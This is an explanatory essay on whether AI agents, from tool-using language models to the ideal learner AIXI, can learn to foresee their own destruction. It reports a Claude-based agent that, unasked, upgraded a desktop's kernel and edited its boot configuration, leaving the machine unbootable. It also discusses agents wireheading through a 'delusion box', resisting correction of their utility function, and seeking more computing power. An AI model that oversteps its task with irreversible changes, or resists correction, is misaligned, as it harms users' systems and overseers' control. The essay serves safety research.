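A language model that has read about a dangerous command does not need to try it to predict the result. Most models have read about shutting down a computer, for example. Such knowledge could make up for many of the missing updates.

A 2024 incident shows a limit of this kind of knowledge. Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organization Redwood Research, asked an agent built on Anthropic's Claude to find his desktop computer on the network and connect to it from his laptop. The agent did so. Without further instructions, it then upgraded the desktop's software, including its Linux kernel, and edited the boot configuration, after which the desktop would no longer boot.

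Kernel upgrades and edits to startup settings are routine, and no manual prohibits either. The harm came from how the changes interacted on that machine, and from making them when nobody had asked. The failed restart would have ended the agent too if its program had been running on the desktop instead of the laptop.

NVIDIA's command filter illustrates a related gap in what a model knows. A model can know exactly what "pkill" does and still use it, because it is a normal way to stop a frozen program. To see the danger, the model also needs to know that its own server or training process is running on the same machine. It cannot learn that from general text about computers, but the developer could include it in the instructions or let the model check which processes are running.

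The instructions can also encourage boldness. Cheng and colleagues tell their models that they have full access to an isolated environment and should feel free to install packages and run experiments. This is good advice in a disposable sandbox, where breaking the machine does little harm. But a model trained this way might carry the habit over to a computer whose contents matter. To decide whether to run a command there, the model must know what the command does and judge how serious the damage would be.

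### Learning from many deaths

Even if no agent learns from its own destruction, a process that compares many agents can learn from the ones that are destroyed. Gwern Branwen's *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* describes a fast inner process, such as a brain or a neural network, that learns efficiently from frequent feedback but may pursue the wrong thing. It runs inside a slow outer process, such as natural selection or bankruptcy, that learns inefficiently but selects for what ultimately matters.

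Gwern imagines running a business in which the only feedback is whether the company goes bankrupt. The company makes millions or billions of decisions and gets one bit of information about all of them, so nobody inside it can tell which decision caused a bankruptcy. Across many companies, however, good decisions will on average be more common among the survivors. Gwern calls learning this way extremely slow and expensive. This kind of learning also requires successful designs to reproduce reliably, which companies do poorly because they cannot copy themselves exactly, whereas software can be copied perfectly.

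Developers can act as the outer process by comparing versions of a model and keeping the one that crashes least. If one version crashes in 1% of runs and another in 2%, a standard statistical test would need about 2,300 runs of each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and about 70 of those runs would crash. The developer would then know which version was safer, but not which command caused the crashes. A training loop that penalized recorded crashes could use the commands themselves as evidence.

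The outer process also needs an accurate count of failed runs. On one of their benchmarks, Chang and colleagues repeat runs that fail because of tool errors instead of counting them as failures. This measures the model's skill more fairly when the tools are unreliable. But if a model sometimes breaks its own tools, those runs are repeated too, and a developer who selects models by that score may not notice the problem.

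### Where the separation weakens

Separating the machines into three groups protects the trainer only from what happens inside the sandbox. It protects the trainer less if agents help build the sandboxes or the trainer itself.

Agents already build training environments. The KwaiKAT Team's AutoBuilder uses one agent to write a script that installs a project's software and runs its tests, and a second agent to check the result. This setup, together with templates and a library of earlier solutions, raised the success rate from 16.5% to 57.2% and produced more than 100,000 environments. The checker accepts an environment only if it finds more than 90% of the expected tests and gets the same results when it runs them again. Any mistake that passes this check stays in the environment where later models train.

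An agent that edits the training loop has even more influence. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) lists ordinary mistakes that can ruin a training run. If nobody limits the number of saved checkpoints, they can fill the disk and crash the run after about 80 steps. If a scoring function returns no value, the training software may silently record a score of 0. If a model makes the first mistake while working on its own training code, the crash stops the loop that should have penalized it. If it makes the second, the loop keeps running but trains the model on false scores. In both cases, someone or something outside the loop has to notice the mistake.

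Models can also affect their successors through training data. Before reinforcement learning, Chang and colleagues trained their model on about nine million examples from 17 public datasets, several of which contain text generated by earlier models, such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS. When the KwaiKAT Team prepares examples for its models, it removes invalid and unstable runs and turns some near misses into clean successes. These steps improve the examples, but they also determine which of an earlier model's mistakes remain in a later model's training data.

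Whether training reduces crashes depends on how developers filter the runs. In the earlier example, method A always survives and scores 0.5, while method B scores 0.8 but crashes 40% of the time. If a model uses them equally often and its successor imitates every surviving run, the successor will use B 37.5% of the time. The next generation will use it about 26% of the time, so the risky method gradually disappears, as it would under natural selection. But if the developers keep only runs that score above 0.6, every remaining example uses B. The next model, trained on examples without a single crash, will then use B every time and crash in 40% of its runs.

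## Can an ideal learner foresee its own destruction?

Today's training systems can learn from crashes because their developers keep the learner on a separate machine. AIXI, Hutter's ideal agent, is a test case for whether a powerful enough learner could do without that separation. It considers a vast range of computable environments and plans perfectly given its beliefs. If even AIXI can't foresee its own destruction, more computing power alone won't solve the problem.

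### The anvil argument

Yudkowsky argued that AIXI would eventually drop an anvil on its own head to see what happened, because it could not represent an outside event changing its own computation. No machine can run AIXI, so the argument requires either a hypothetical computer with unlimited power or an approximation such as AIXItl, which considers only programs up to a certain length and running time.

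Bensinger makes the argument in *The Problem with AIXI* through a debate with Xia, a fictional defender of AIXI. Each of AIXI's hypotheses is a program that takes in actions and returns percepts, meaning observations and rewards. AIXI could therefore learn a lot about anvils and computers, and might predict exactly how its own casing would break. But Bensinger argues that every hypothesis keeps returning percepts whatever happens to the casing, and none represents the end of AIXI's calculation. A robot with a dirty camera lens might expect to see better after smashing the camera.

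In Bensinger's view, sensors inside the hardware wouldn't help. Suppose a scanner reports the state of every transistor. AIXI could learn to predict the readings perfectly, but its planning formula would still assume that it will choose the best action at every later step, with its memory intact.

Xia then suggests adding programs that can halt. Bensinger replies that such programs would have too little weight, because AIXI halves a program's weight for each extra bit of length. If the instruction "stop when the anvil lands" takes 20 bits, a program that includes it has about a millionth of the weight of the same program without it. Until the anvil lands, both programs predict the same percepts, so no experience can reduce this difference in weight.

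### Could AIXI learn from warnings?

Hutter doesn't expect the anvil problem to matter in practice. According to a comment on *The Problem with AIXI* by Cole Wyeth, who studies AIXI with him, Hutter thinks AIXI would watch its own actions through its camera, as people see their own hands write, and would form a model of almost all its hardware.

An anonymous AIXI specialist who replied to Bensinger's series denied that the end of observation is a special case. An agent could just as well expect a black screen and a fixed low reward forever, and AIXI does consider programs that produce this. The specialist added that any learner, including a person, may fail to recognize a danger before seeing evidence of it. One parent in the debate said that only precautions and close supervision had kept their children from the same kind of mistake.

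Designers could give AIXI graded punishments, for example by gradually lowering its reward as it lifts the anvil higher. They could also damage it slightly, perhaps with a magnet that slows one of its arms, which would show AIXI that changes to its hardware affect what its actions achieve. Another reader imagined AIXI running on linked machines in several places. If someone destroyed one machine, AIXI would lose its ability to see and act in that place, and could learn that such losses reduce its reward.

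Bensinger answers that some dangers give no warning. Designers can punish a robot for approaching cliffs if it has no reason to be near them. But a robot that rescues mountain climbers has to work at the edge, where a fatal movement can be very similar to one the job requires. Designers also can't punish an approach to a danger they haven't thought of. AIXI might also notice that punishments come from a person pressing a button, and test whether the cliff is still unpleasant when nobody is there to press it.

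Bensinger also distinguishes a lack of data, which affects every learner, from a biased starting point. A person who sees an anvil crush someone else concludes that an anvil would end their own experience too, because they take themselves to be the same kind of thing. Bensinger argues that AIXI has no such reason to generalize. It could watch an anvil destroy a robot identical to its own and treat this as one more observation, because it has no hypothesis in which it is a machine. This bias is a stronger objection to AIXI than the lack of data, because it doesn't affect every learner equally.

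Readers disagreed about how biased AIXI's starting point is. One argued that a program that simulates physics needs no special rule for the anvil, because the laws of physics already describe the crushed computer. On this view, the program would need an extra rule to keep producing normal percepts afterwards. Another replied that every program AIXI considers must already treat the computer as special, because some rule has to turn that part of the simulated world into AIXI's percepts.

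Neither side established what the shortest such rule would do once the computer was in pieces. A rule that reads whatever is at a certain location will return noise from the rubble, while one that first searches for an intact memory chip may search forever and return nothing.

### Death as missing probability

AIXI's hypotheses include programs that stop producing percepts. Wyeth's *Responses to all criticisms of AIXI* calls Bensinger's account of death "somewhat incorrect" because it does not account for them. A program can stop producing percepts by halting, or by looping forever after it has printed, say, a hundred of them. No algorithm can separate all such programs from the rest, so AIXI's mixture has to include them.

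As a result, AIXI's probabilities for the next percept can sum to less than 1. Mathematicians call such an assignment a semimeasure. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* explains that a semimeasure gives the probability that a sequence begins in a certain way, when the sequence may stop after a finite number of symbols. If $\nu$ is a semimeasure, $h$ is the history and $a$ is the next action, the missing probability is

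$$L_\nu(h a) = 1 - \sum_{e} \nu(e \mid h a)$$

where the sum covers every possible percept $e$.

For example, suppose AIXI is considering a command and has three hypotheses left. A program with weight 0.5 predicts a normal screen, one with weight 0.3 predicts a black screen, and one with weight 0.2 outputs nothing. The probabilities of the percepts sum to 0.8, so the missing probability is 0.2.

*Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) interprets this missing probability as the agent's estimate of its chance of dying at that step, where dying means receiving no more percepts and taking no more actions. A policy chooses an action only after it receives a percept, so the interaction ends if none arrives.

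They compare this with a more familiar definition, in which death is a state that the agent can never leave and in which it always receives the same percept. From any environment $\mu$ they construct a second environment $\mu'$ with such a death state. Ordinary percepts keep their probabilities, and a new death percept, with a reward of 0, receives the missing probability, so the probabilities in $\mu'$ sum to 1. Once the death percept has appeared, it repeats for ever.

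Martin and colleagues prove that every policy has the same value in $\mu$ and $\mu'$. The value is a sum of possible rewards, each multiplied by its probability and its discount. The terms for ordinary percepts are the same in both environments, and the terms for the death percept are all zero. Death is therefore worth 0 to AIXI, although its design doesn't specify that number. In the example, if a normal screen leads to 10 more points and a black screen to 2, the command is worth $0.5 \times 10 + 0.3 \times 2 = 5.6$.

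This proof uses a version of AIXI that counts the rewards an agent receives before it dies. Demski and Garrabrant's formula instead leaves out of the sum any program that stops producing output before the final step, along with the rewards it predicted earlier.

The equivalence supports the specialist's claim that silence is no different from a permanent black screen, if the black screen always gives a reward of 0. It also shows that an agent can plan to avoid death without an explicit concept of it.

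### Why a change of scale can make death attractive

Subtracting 1 from every reward shouldn't normally change what an agent does. Suppose it has ten steps left and can earn 0.7 per step by working or 0.2 by idling. The subtraction lowers both totals by 10, so working is still better than idling. But a command that kills the agent at once produces no rewards, so the subtraction leaves its total unchanged.

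| Choice | Total with rewards from 0 to 1 | Total after subtracting 1 from each reward |
|---|---|---|
| Work for ten steps | 7 | −3 |
| Idle for ten steps | 2 | −8 |
| Run the fatal command | 0 | 0 |

The subtraction turns death from the worst outcome into the best. Martin and colleagues prove the general result for an agent that knows its environment. If rewards are never negative and some available action is worth more than 0, the agent never takes an action certain to kill it immediately. If all rewards are negative, it takes such an action whenever it can.

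The training loop that discarded crashes and used a baseline of zero also counted a missing outcome as 0 unless the designer chose a score for it. If AIXI's model includes a death state with its own reward, subtracting 1 from every reward lowers that one too.

Martin and colleagues tentatively suggest using the effect as a safety device. An agent with negative rewards would have a reason to destroy itself once it became capable enough, instead of improving itself further. They acknowledge that such an agent would itself be dangerous, and that giving it a reasonably safe way to destroy itself would be a serious design problem.

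### Survival makes AIXI more confident

AIXI doesn't know its environment, so it also has to learn how dangerous the environment is. For any risky environment $\mu$, there is a safe counterpart that predicts the same percepts in the same proportions but never goes silent:

$$\mu_{\text{norm}}(e \mid h a) = \frac{\mu(e \mid h a)}{\sum_{z} \mu(z \mid h a)}$$

Each time AIXI receives a percept, Bayes' rule multiplies the ratio of its belief in $\mu$ to its belief in $\mu_{\text{norm}}$ by $1 - L_\mu$, the probability that it would have survived that step in $\mu$. Martin and colleagues prove that the ratio can therefore never rise. Suppose the true risk of death is 0.005 per step and AIXI initially considers the two environments equally likely. After surviving 1,000 steps, it will consider the safe environment, $\mu_{\text{norm}}$, about 150 times as likely as the true one, $\mu$.

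Only AIXI's death could be evidence for $\mu$, and AIXI can't learn from its own death. Martin and colleagues call this an observation selection effect. It resembles the bias in a training set that contains only episodes the agent survived, where the evidence of danger also never reaches the learner.

But AIXI isn't making an error in reasoning. If Thomas is right, its survival is real evidence of safety, as it was for the agent that read its own unbroken log. An agent that survives a dangerous environment by luck will wrongly conclude from this evidence that the environment is safe.

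A further theorem shows that, in histories that never end, AIXI's estimate of its chance of dying at the next step approaches zero, whatever the true risk. With a constant risk of 0.005 per step, the chance of lasting even 10,000 steps is about 2 in $10^{22}$, so almost no agent would get near the limit.

AIXI's growing confidence also applies only to the actions it takes. Martin and colleagues imagine an agent that can either stay on safe ground or jump off a cliff to certain death. If AIXI starts out believing that the cliff is probably fatal, it never jumps. The safe ground produces the same percepts whether or not the cliff is fatal, so AIXI keeps its belief about the cliff. AIXI has to take risks and survive them to become sure that it can't die.

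### What if missing probability does not mean death?

A designer could avoid missing probability by normalizing the mixture, which means scaling AIXI's probabilities up at each step so that they sum to 1. In the three-program example, the probability of a normal screen would rise from 0.5 to 0.625, that of a black screen from 0.3 to 0.375, and the command's value from 5.6 to 7. If a safe alternative is worth 6, AIXI chooses the safe action, but its normalized version runs the command.

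With normalization, subtracting 1 from every reward once again has no effect on the agent's choices, because every possible future contains the same number of rewards. But normalization also makes the agent plan as if the programs that predict silence were wrong. Bensinger's description would fit this agent well, although the agent could still expect a permanent black screen.

Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, question whether an agent should interpret a program's silence as its own death. The program may only have failed as a predictor, and they know of no strong argument that missing probability tends to match a real chance of dying. They propose treating the missing probability as ignorance, meaning that anything might happen next and the agent assigns no probabilities to the possibilities. A cautious agent then values each action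 by its worst possible continuation.

They describe a "perilous" environment with two actions. The safe action always pays 1. The perilous one pays 2, but half the time the interaction ends before the reward arrives. A reward at step $t$ counts for $2^{-t}$ of its face value. An agent that always plays safe earns $\sum_t 2^{-t} = 1$. One that always takes the perilous action has to survive $t$ coin tosses to receive its reward at step $t$, so if death is worth 0, its expected total is $\sum_t 2 \times 2^{-t} \times 2^{-t} = 2/3$. Other treatments of the missing probability reverse the choice:

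| Treatment of missing probability | Always safe | Always perilous |
|---|---|---|
| Death, worth 0 | 1 | 2/3 |
| Ignorance, valued by the worst case | 1 | 4/3 |
| Normalized away | 1 | 2 |

The cautious agent chooses the perilous action because every reward in this environment is either 1 or 2. The worst continuation it considers is a reward of 1 at every later step, which is better than death. If 0 were also a possible reward, the worst case would be 0 forever, and the cautious agent would agree with the agent that treats silence as death. Wyeth and Hutter prove that the two agents' values are always equal when rewards are never negative and 0 is a possible reward.

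AIXI's caution about missing percepts therefore depends on how its designer scores them. Wyeth and Hutter also point out that ignorance alone doesn't justify expecting the worst.

### An agent whose code the environment can overwrite

In all these versions of AIXI, the agent's code is outside the environment. Ring and Orseau moved it inside in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011). As with their later space-embedded agent, the environment can change the code between steps. When planning, the 2011 agent predicts which code it will have at each later step, so it can foresee damage to its own decision-making.

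Ring and Orseau also gave the agent a "delusion box", a device it can program to alter its own observations, including its reward. An agent that seeks only reward will set the box to give it the maximum reward of 1 at every step. They calculate that it will do this once the probability it assigns to the box existing exceeds $1/(2 - \bar r)$, if not sooner, where $\bar r$ is the average reward it expects without the box. If $\bar r$ is 0.5, the threshold is 2/3.

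While the agent uses the box, it can lose reward only if something changes its code. Ring and Orseau compare this reward-seeking agent with a "survival agent", which receives 1 point at each step if its code is still the original and 0 otherwise. In their main example, the environment can replace the agent's code only with that of a "simpleton" that makes the box output 0, so the reward-seeking agent also receives 1 exactly when its code is intact. It can still see the world behind the box, so it can look out for threats. The best reward-seeking agent therefore behaves exactly like the best survival agent.

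Ring and Orseau expect this to hold more widely, but they offer arguments rather than proofs, and the argument for the main example concerns an agent that already knows its environment. An agent that has to learn may become too cautious. They describe an environment that deletes a survival agent's code for one step whenever the agent takes a certain action. After enough deletions, the agent never takes that action again, so it won't find out if the action later becomes harmless. The agent can learn to avoid the action only because the environment restores its code after each deletion.

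### When is the ability to modify oneself harmless?

An agent may also change its own code, deliberately or by accident. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016), each action both affects the world and sets the agent's policy or utility function for the next step. A utility function is the rule the agent uses to score what happens. The paper's examples of self-modification include a Mars rover that drives into a rock and damages its computer.

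They compare three ways in which an agent might value its future:

- A "hedonistic" agent scores each future step with the utility function it will have by then.
- An "ignorant" agent uses its present utility function and assumes that its present policy will keep choosing its actions.
- A "realistic" agent also uses its present utility function, but it predicts the actions of whichever policy it will really have.

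Suppose a program expects to earn 6 points by sorting files over the next ten steps. One command would change its utility function to give 1 point per step no matter what it does, and the program would then stop sorting. A second command would erase its ability to sort. The table shows how many points each agent expects.

| Agent | No change | Give 1 point for anything | Erase the ability to sort |
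|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 6 | 10 | 6 |
| Ignorant | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Realistic | 6 | 0 | 0 |

The hedonistic agent rewrites its utility function. The ignorant agent is indifferent to self-modification, so it may ruin itself by accident. The realistic agent refuses to rewrite its utility function or make changes that would ruin it. Everitt and colleagues prove that if a realistic agent's first policy is optimal, any policy it switches to will also act optimally by its original utility function. They conclude that the ability to self-modify is harmless only if the agent anticipates the effects of a modification and judges them by its current utility function.

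They describe dualistic agents as typically ignorant in this sense. AIXI's planning formula fits the description because it assumes that AIXI will choose the best action at every later turn. This makes the anvil argument more precise. Expecting the same percepts and the same good choices whether or not the anvil lands is enough to put AIXI in danger, even if it has no strange beliefs about life after the anvil.

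In Everitt and colleagues' model, however, a modification never directly affects what the agent observes next. A real agent with a damaged computer would see its actions start to go wrong and could learn from that. The model also assumes that the agent knows which of its own actions modify it, and leaves out changes made by anyone else.

"Harmless" here means harmless according to the original utility function. If designers made a mistake in that function, a realistic agent would resist their attempts to correct it. The agent might also stop itself from exploring, because exploration usually lowers the score it expects.

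### Losing and gaining computing power

Wyeth has studied whether AIXI could learn about its hardware by noticing when its actions go wrong. The answer depends on how AIXI treats past actions that it wouldn't have chosen. Ordinary AIXI doesn't treat them as evidence about how its environment works. Wyeth's modified version works out which actions it should have taken and can use its camera to compare them with what its body did.

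Suppose engineers briefly interfere with the modified agent's computer without destroying it. The agent can learn that certain physical events make its body act differently from how it chose. Wyeth proves that if some computable process alters its actions, the modified agent does as well as ordinary AIXI would in an environment with that process built in. Wyeth also argues, less formally, that an agent with this experience and a good knowledge of physics would expect an anvil to disrupt all its later actions, possibly leaving it with no reward forever.

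This defence depends on engineers providing the right experience before the agent is free to act. *Responses to all criticisms of AIXI* suggests that pain played a similar role in human evolution. People protected their bodies for thousands of years while believing that the mind was separate from the body.

Gains in computing power are harder to handle. AIXI already has unlimited power, so only an approximation of it can be upgraded. An approximation that received a faster computer and rechecked its earlier decisions would find that some were poor. It might conclude that something had been altering its actions and that more computing power reduced the problem, which would give it a reason to seek more. Wyeth hasn't been able to prove that this would happen, because the approximation's answers may not settle steadily as its power increases.

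An agent can also test the effects of losing computing power by running a slower copy of itself, but it can't run a copy that needs more power than it has. Wyeth accepts that gains may be harder to understand than losses, and considers the question open. He also agrees with critics that AIXI is not a model of self-improvement, since an already optimal agent has nothing to improve.

### Which form of the anvil argument survives?

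Bensinger's claim that AIXI has no hypothesis in which its percepts stop is wrong for AIXI as Hutter defined it. Yudkowsky's prediction that AIXI would drop the anvil just to see what happened doesn't follow either. AIXI seeks reward, so it would drop the anvil only if it expected the result to be worth the risk. Wyeth looked for a solid formal proof that AIXI can't work as an embedded agent and found none. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, which he wrote with Hutter, reports both positive and negative results, mainly for a variant that predicts its own actions together with its percepts.

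A weaker argument still holds, which is that AIXI is not guaranteed to give enough weight to the possibility of silence or zero reward before its first fatal event. That weight depends partly on which universal computer runs its hypotheses, because a program that is short on one computer may be long on another. If AIXI initially assigns too low a probability to a command being fatal and survives the first few uses by luck, that probability will fall further.

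An ideal learner such as AIXI can learn from minor damage to foresee its destruction when the danger has milder forms, as heat and motor wear do. A kernel panic often has no milder form, because the machine may work normally until the command that halts it. To foresee the panic, AIXI would have to see other computers crash and conclude that its own percepts come from the same kind of computer. Its hypotheses allow for this conclusion, but no one has shown that they make it likely.

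## Is the cause the agent's place in the world, or mistakes that cannot be undone?

AIXI may underestimate the chance that a command is fatal, and then never get the opportunity to correct itself. The same could happen to an agent that is safely outside its environment. If a robot's controller runs on a computer in the next room, the robot can still drive off a cliff, and the undamaged controller will see a black screen and receive no reward from then on. This suggests a rival diagnosis, that the problem is hard because some mistakes are final, and it matters little whether they damage the agent or something else.

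One commenter in the online debate about the anvil argued that critics of AIXI were treating two problems as one. The first is how to learn by trial and error in an unknown world where some mistakes are final. The commenter said researchers had long known about this problem and had avoided it by assumption. The commenter doubted that it has a general solution, and thought the learner would need supervision or prior knowledge of its particular environment. The second problem is how to make decisions when actions may change the agent. The commenter thought this was easier, because a computable agent, unlike AIXI, can include itself in its model of the world.

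### Traps and ergodicity

Standard reinforcement learning usually assumes that the environment is ergodic, meaning that an agent in any state can eventually reach any other state by following a suitable policy. No mistake is then final, so an algorithm can explore by favouring states it has rarely visited. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (2012) points out that most physical systems are not ergodic, because they would break before the agent had explored very much.

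Ergodicity rules out traps, which are states from which the agent can no longer reach good outcomes. In *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, Kosoy (2019) uses two environments to show that no algorithm can always avoid traps. In one environment, the agent earns 1 point per step as long as it takes action $a$, but action $b$ leads to a state where it earns 0 forever. In the other, $a$ and $b$ are swapped. An agent that doesn't know which environment it is in can't find out without risking the trap.

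Theorists measure such losses by regret, the expected reward of the best policy minus the agent's. They usually want regret to grow more slowly than time, so that the average loss per step shrinks to zero. In Kosoy's example, which doesn't involve the agent's hardware, an agent that picks its first action at random has an expected loss of about 500 points over 1,000 steps and about 500,000 over a million, so its expected loss per step stays at about half a point.

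Dividing time into episodes can hide the problem. If the environment resets after each episode, a trap ruins only one episode. Some theorists instead let the damage persist but judge each episode from the state earlier episodes left the agent in, so falling into a trap counts against the agent only once. Kosoy observes that algorithms designed for low regret in this sense eventually enter every trap they encounter.

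*Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (Baumann, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) shows how averages over short runs can also mislead. The paper applies "ergodic" to rewards as well as environments. Rewards are ergodic if the average over one very long run equals the average over many separate runs. In the paper's example, a robot earns 100 points per delivery, minus 1 for each time step. A direct route takes 10 steps but passes through a crowd, with a 1% chance per trip that someone destroys the robot. A safe route takes 20 steps.

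The direct route averages about 89 points per trip and the safe route 80. But a robot that always takes the direct route has a 37% chance of surviving 100 trips, and the safe route has the higher expected total over 23 or more trips. A designer who tested each trip with a new robot would choose the wrong route. Summing expected rewards over the robot's whole working life would give the right answer, if the designer knew about the 1% risk of losing the robot on each trip.

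### How much exploration is too much?

Without ergodicity, theorists can ask for less than low regret. A policy $\pi$ is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every computable environment $\mu$, with probability 1,

$$V^*_\mu(h_{<t}) - V^\pi_\mu(h_{<t}) \to 0 \quad \text{as } t \to \infty$$

Here $V^\pi_\mu(h_{<t})$ is the policy's expected discounted future reward after the history $h_{<t}$, and $V^*_\mu(h_{<t})$ is the highest expected discounted future reward that any policy could achieve from the same point. Weak asymptotic optimality requires only that the gap between them, averaged over time, approaches zero.

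This standard is lenient because it compares the agent only with what is still possible. *AIXIjs* (2017) notes that once the agent is in a trap, every policy counts as optimal, since no other policy would do better there.

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019), in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, designed an agent called Inq that meets the strong standard if it cares about a limited stretch of the future. The more Inq expects to learn from exploring, the more likely it is to explore. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, proved that any agent that meets this standard is in danger, under the assumption that no course of action in the true environment leads to nearly maximal rewards forever (the No Heaven assumption). For any event, such an agent will, with probability 1, either cause the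 event or permanently run out of recognizable opportunities to cause it.

If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or unable to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation. A chess program loses nothing by being unable to destroy itself, but a person or an autopilot could become unable to do so only by losing many other abilities.

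The proof shows that the agent has to try everything again and again. Suppose it has tried a risky command $n$ times without benefit. In some computable environment, everything so far would have looked the same, but the next attempt would bring maximal rewards forever. The agent's guarantee covers that environment too, so it can't stop after $n$ attempts. This is true for every $n$, so the agent never stops trying the command. If each attempt has at least a probability $\varepsilon$ of destroying the agent, the chance that it survives $N$ attempts is at most

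$$(1-\varepsilon)^N$$

which approaches zero as $N$ grows. With $\varepsilon = 0.001$, the chance of surviving 5,000 attempts is below 1%.

As a child, one of the researchers wondered whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. An asymptotically optimal agent would have to jump to find out. The researcher thought it unlikely that he could fly and never tried, but it bothered him that he could never settle the matter and might be missing out.

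The theorem supports the view that the cause is mistakes that cannot be undone, because its agent is dualistic and its policy keeps choosing actions even after the agent's "destruction". Cohen and colleagues deliberately leave that word open, so it could mean that all later rewards are 0 or that the agent's actions no longer affect what it observes. In both cases, too much exploration ruins the agent even though its computation is unaffected.

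### Priors that stop exploration

The guarantee in the theorem covers even environments whose laws of physics change tomorrow. A Bayes-optimal agent starts with a prior, which gives each possible environment a probability, and explores only when it expects to gain more reward than it loses. If it considers such environments unlikely, it has little reason to prepare for them. AIXI is Bayes-optimal but not asymptotically optimal.

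Cohen and colleagues give an example in which such an agent stops exploring. One action always pays 0.5. The other pays 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on, but the agent thinks there is a 50% chance that this step will never come. There is a 25% chance that the second action pays 1 from the start. With a discount rate of 0.9, trying it once at the start and then going back to the first action if it fails is worth

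$$0.25 \times 1 + 0.75 \times 0.9 \times 0.5 = 0.5875$$

which is better than the 0.5 from never trying it. These values are scaled so that a reward of 1 at every step is worth 1. But if the agent tries the second action at step 100 and gets nothing, the probability that it will never pay rises to 102/103. Another attempt is then worth at most 0.455, so the agent never tries again. If the second action starts paying at step 200, the agent will earn half of what it could from then on. Cohen and colleagues think that giving up in this way seems reasonable, given what happens to agents that never give up.

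However, a bad prior can prevent exploration altogether. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, show how to construct one for any computable policy $\pi$, including "do nothing". They start with AIXI's usual mixture of environments, $\xi$, and add an environment $\nu$. As long as the agent follows $\pi$, $\nu$ produces the same observations and rewards as $\xi$. As soon as the agent does anything else, $\nu$ gives it a reward of 0 forever. The new mixture is

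$$\xi' = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\nu + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi$$

This prior still gives some weight to every environment that AIXI normally considers. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.01, AIXI is about 99% sure that disobeying $\pi$ leads to permanent punishment. On a scale from 0 to 1, it values disobedience at less than 0.01, so it obeys whenever it expects obedience to bring more than that. Obeying gives it no evidence against this belief, because $\nu$ and $\xi$ make the same predictions until it disobeys. Leike and Hutter call this a dogmatic prior. With such a prior, AIXI could operate a computer for years and use only one harmless command, convinced that every other command would wipe the disk.

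Adding exploration can fix this. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* mentions Thompson sampling, in which the agent picks a hypothesis at random, in proportion to its beliefs, and acts for a while as if it were true. But Thompson sampling makes the agent asymptotically optimal in the weak sense, and Cohen and colleagues' paper has a version of the theorem for such agents too. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes the dilemma that an asymptotically optimal agent has to explore every trap, because any of them might contain hidden treasure.

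*Evolving Robustness–Exploration Trade-off in Online Reinforcement Learning via Quantile Bayesian Risk MDPs* (2026) finds the same trade-off in agents designed to be cautious, which judge each action by a pessimistic estimate of its value. In one example, a safe action gives a fixed reward, but the agent learns nothing from it. Another action gives no reward at first but reveals whether the environment is good or bad. An agent with a fixed level of pessimism may choose the safe action forever and so never get the evidence that would correct it, which the paper calls a "self-confirming trap". Caution can be worthwhile while the agent is very uncertain but become harmful later.

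*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) tests an agent that does not assign a probability to its environment being risky and instead prepares for the worst case. When only 1% of the test environments were risky, this agent had substantially higher regret than ordinary Bayesian agents. Neither a rule that favors caution nor one that favors exploration can be right in every environment, so the agent needs another source of information.

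### Asking for help

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* sorts the ways around this problem into three groups: assuming that every error is recoverable, giving the agent prior knowledge of the dangers, and letting it ask for help. The commenter in the anvil debate expected the last two options.

Kosoy's agent can hand any decision to an advisor and watch what the advisor does. It considers a finite number of hypotheses, each describing both the environment and the advisor. From time to time, it picks one at random, weighted by how likely it thinks each one is, and follows the best policy under that hypothesis. Before each action, it checks whether, under every hypothesis it hasn't discarded, the advisor might take that action. If so, it treats the action as safe; otherwise, it asks the advisor to act.

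This works if the advisor never enters a trap and always has at least a small chance of choosing the best action. The advisor can otherwise be quite bad at the task. If the agent plans 10,000 times further ahead, Kosoy's bound on the number of requests grows by a factor of about 10 and the bound on total regret by about 1,000, so the bound on average loss per step shrinks. The result covers only environments with finitely many states that the agent can observe directly.

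Cohen and colleagues (2020) extend the idea to all computable environments with an agent called Mentee, which asks a mentor to act when it expects to learn a lot from watching. They prove that Mentee's probability of asking approaches zero and that its performance eventually at least matches the mentor's. They tested it on a ten-by-ten grid in which about a fifth of the cells were traps that gave a reward of −30 at every later step. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Mentee asked for help on about 7% of steps and did better than the mentor. It also did better than Inq and two other asymptotically optimal agents, all of which explored until they fell into traps.

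A mentor can protect an agent from dangers that the mentor wouldn't recognize. A mentor who has never heard of a particular fatal sequence of commands is unlikely to type it by chance, but might approve it if an agent suggested it. But Mentee's guarantee doesn't cover its own choices, and when it acts without the mentor, it may generalize badly and destroy itself.

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, set a stricter goal. They judge the agent by the product of its chances of avoiding catastrophe at each step, because small risks add up. They prove that, in general, any algorithm must either constantly ask a mentor for help or be almost certain to cause a catastrophe. An agent can avoid both outcomes if the mentor's behaviour is simple enough to learn in an ordinary setting without catastrophes.

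In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Russell and two co-authors extend this to agents that also have to earn rewards. Their agent keeps a list of situations where the mentor has shown it what to do. Before acting, it looks for a similar situation where the mentor took the same action, and it asks for help if it finds none. The agent requires a closer match when the planned running time $T$ is longer, so its total extra risk compared with the mentor's approaches zero as $T$ grows. Its average reward also approaches the mentor's, and it asks for help on a shrinking share of steps.

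That share may shrink very slowly. If $n$ numbers describe each situation, the number of requests grows roughly as

$$T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$$

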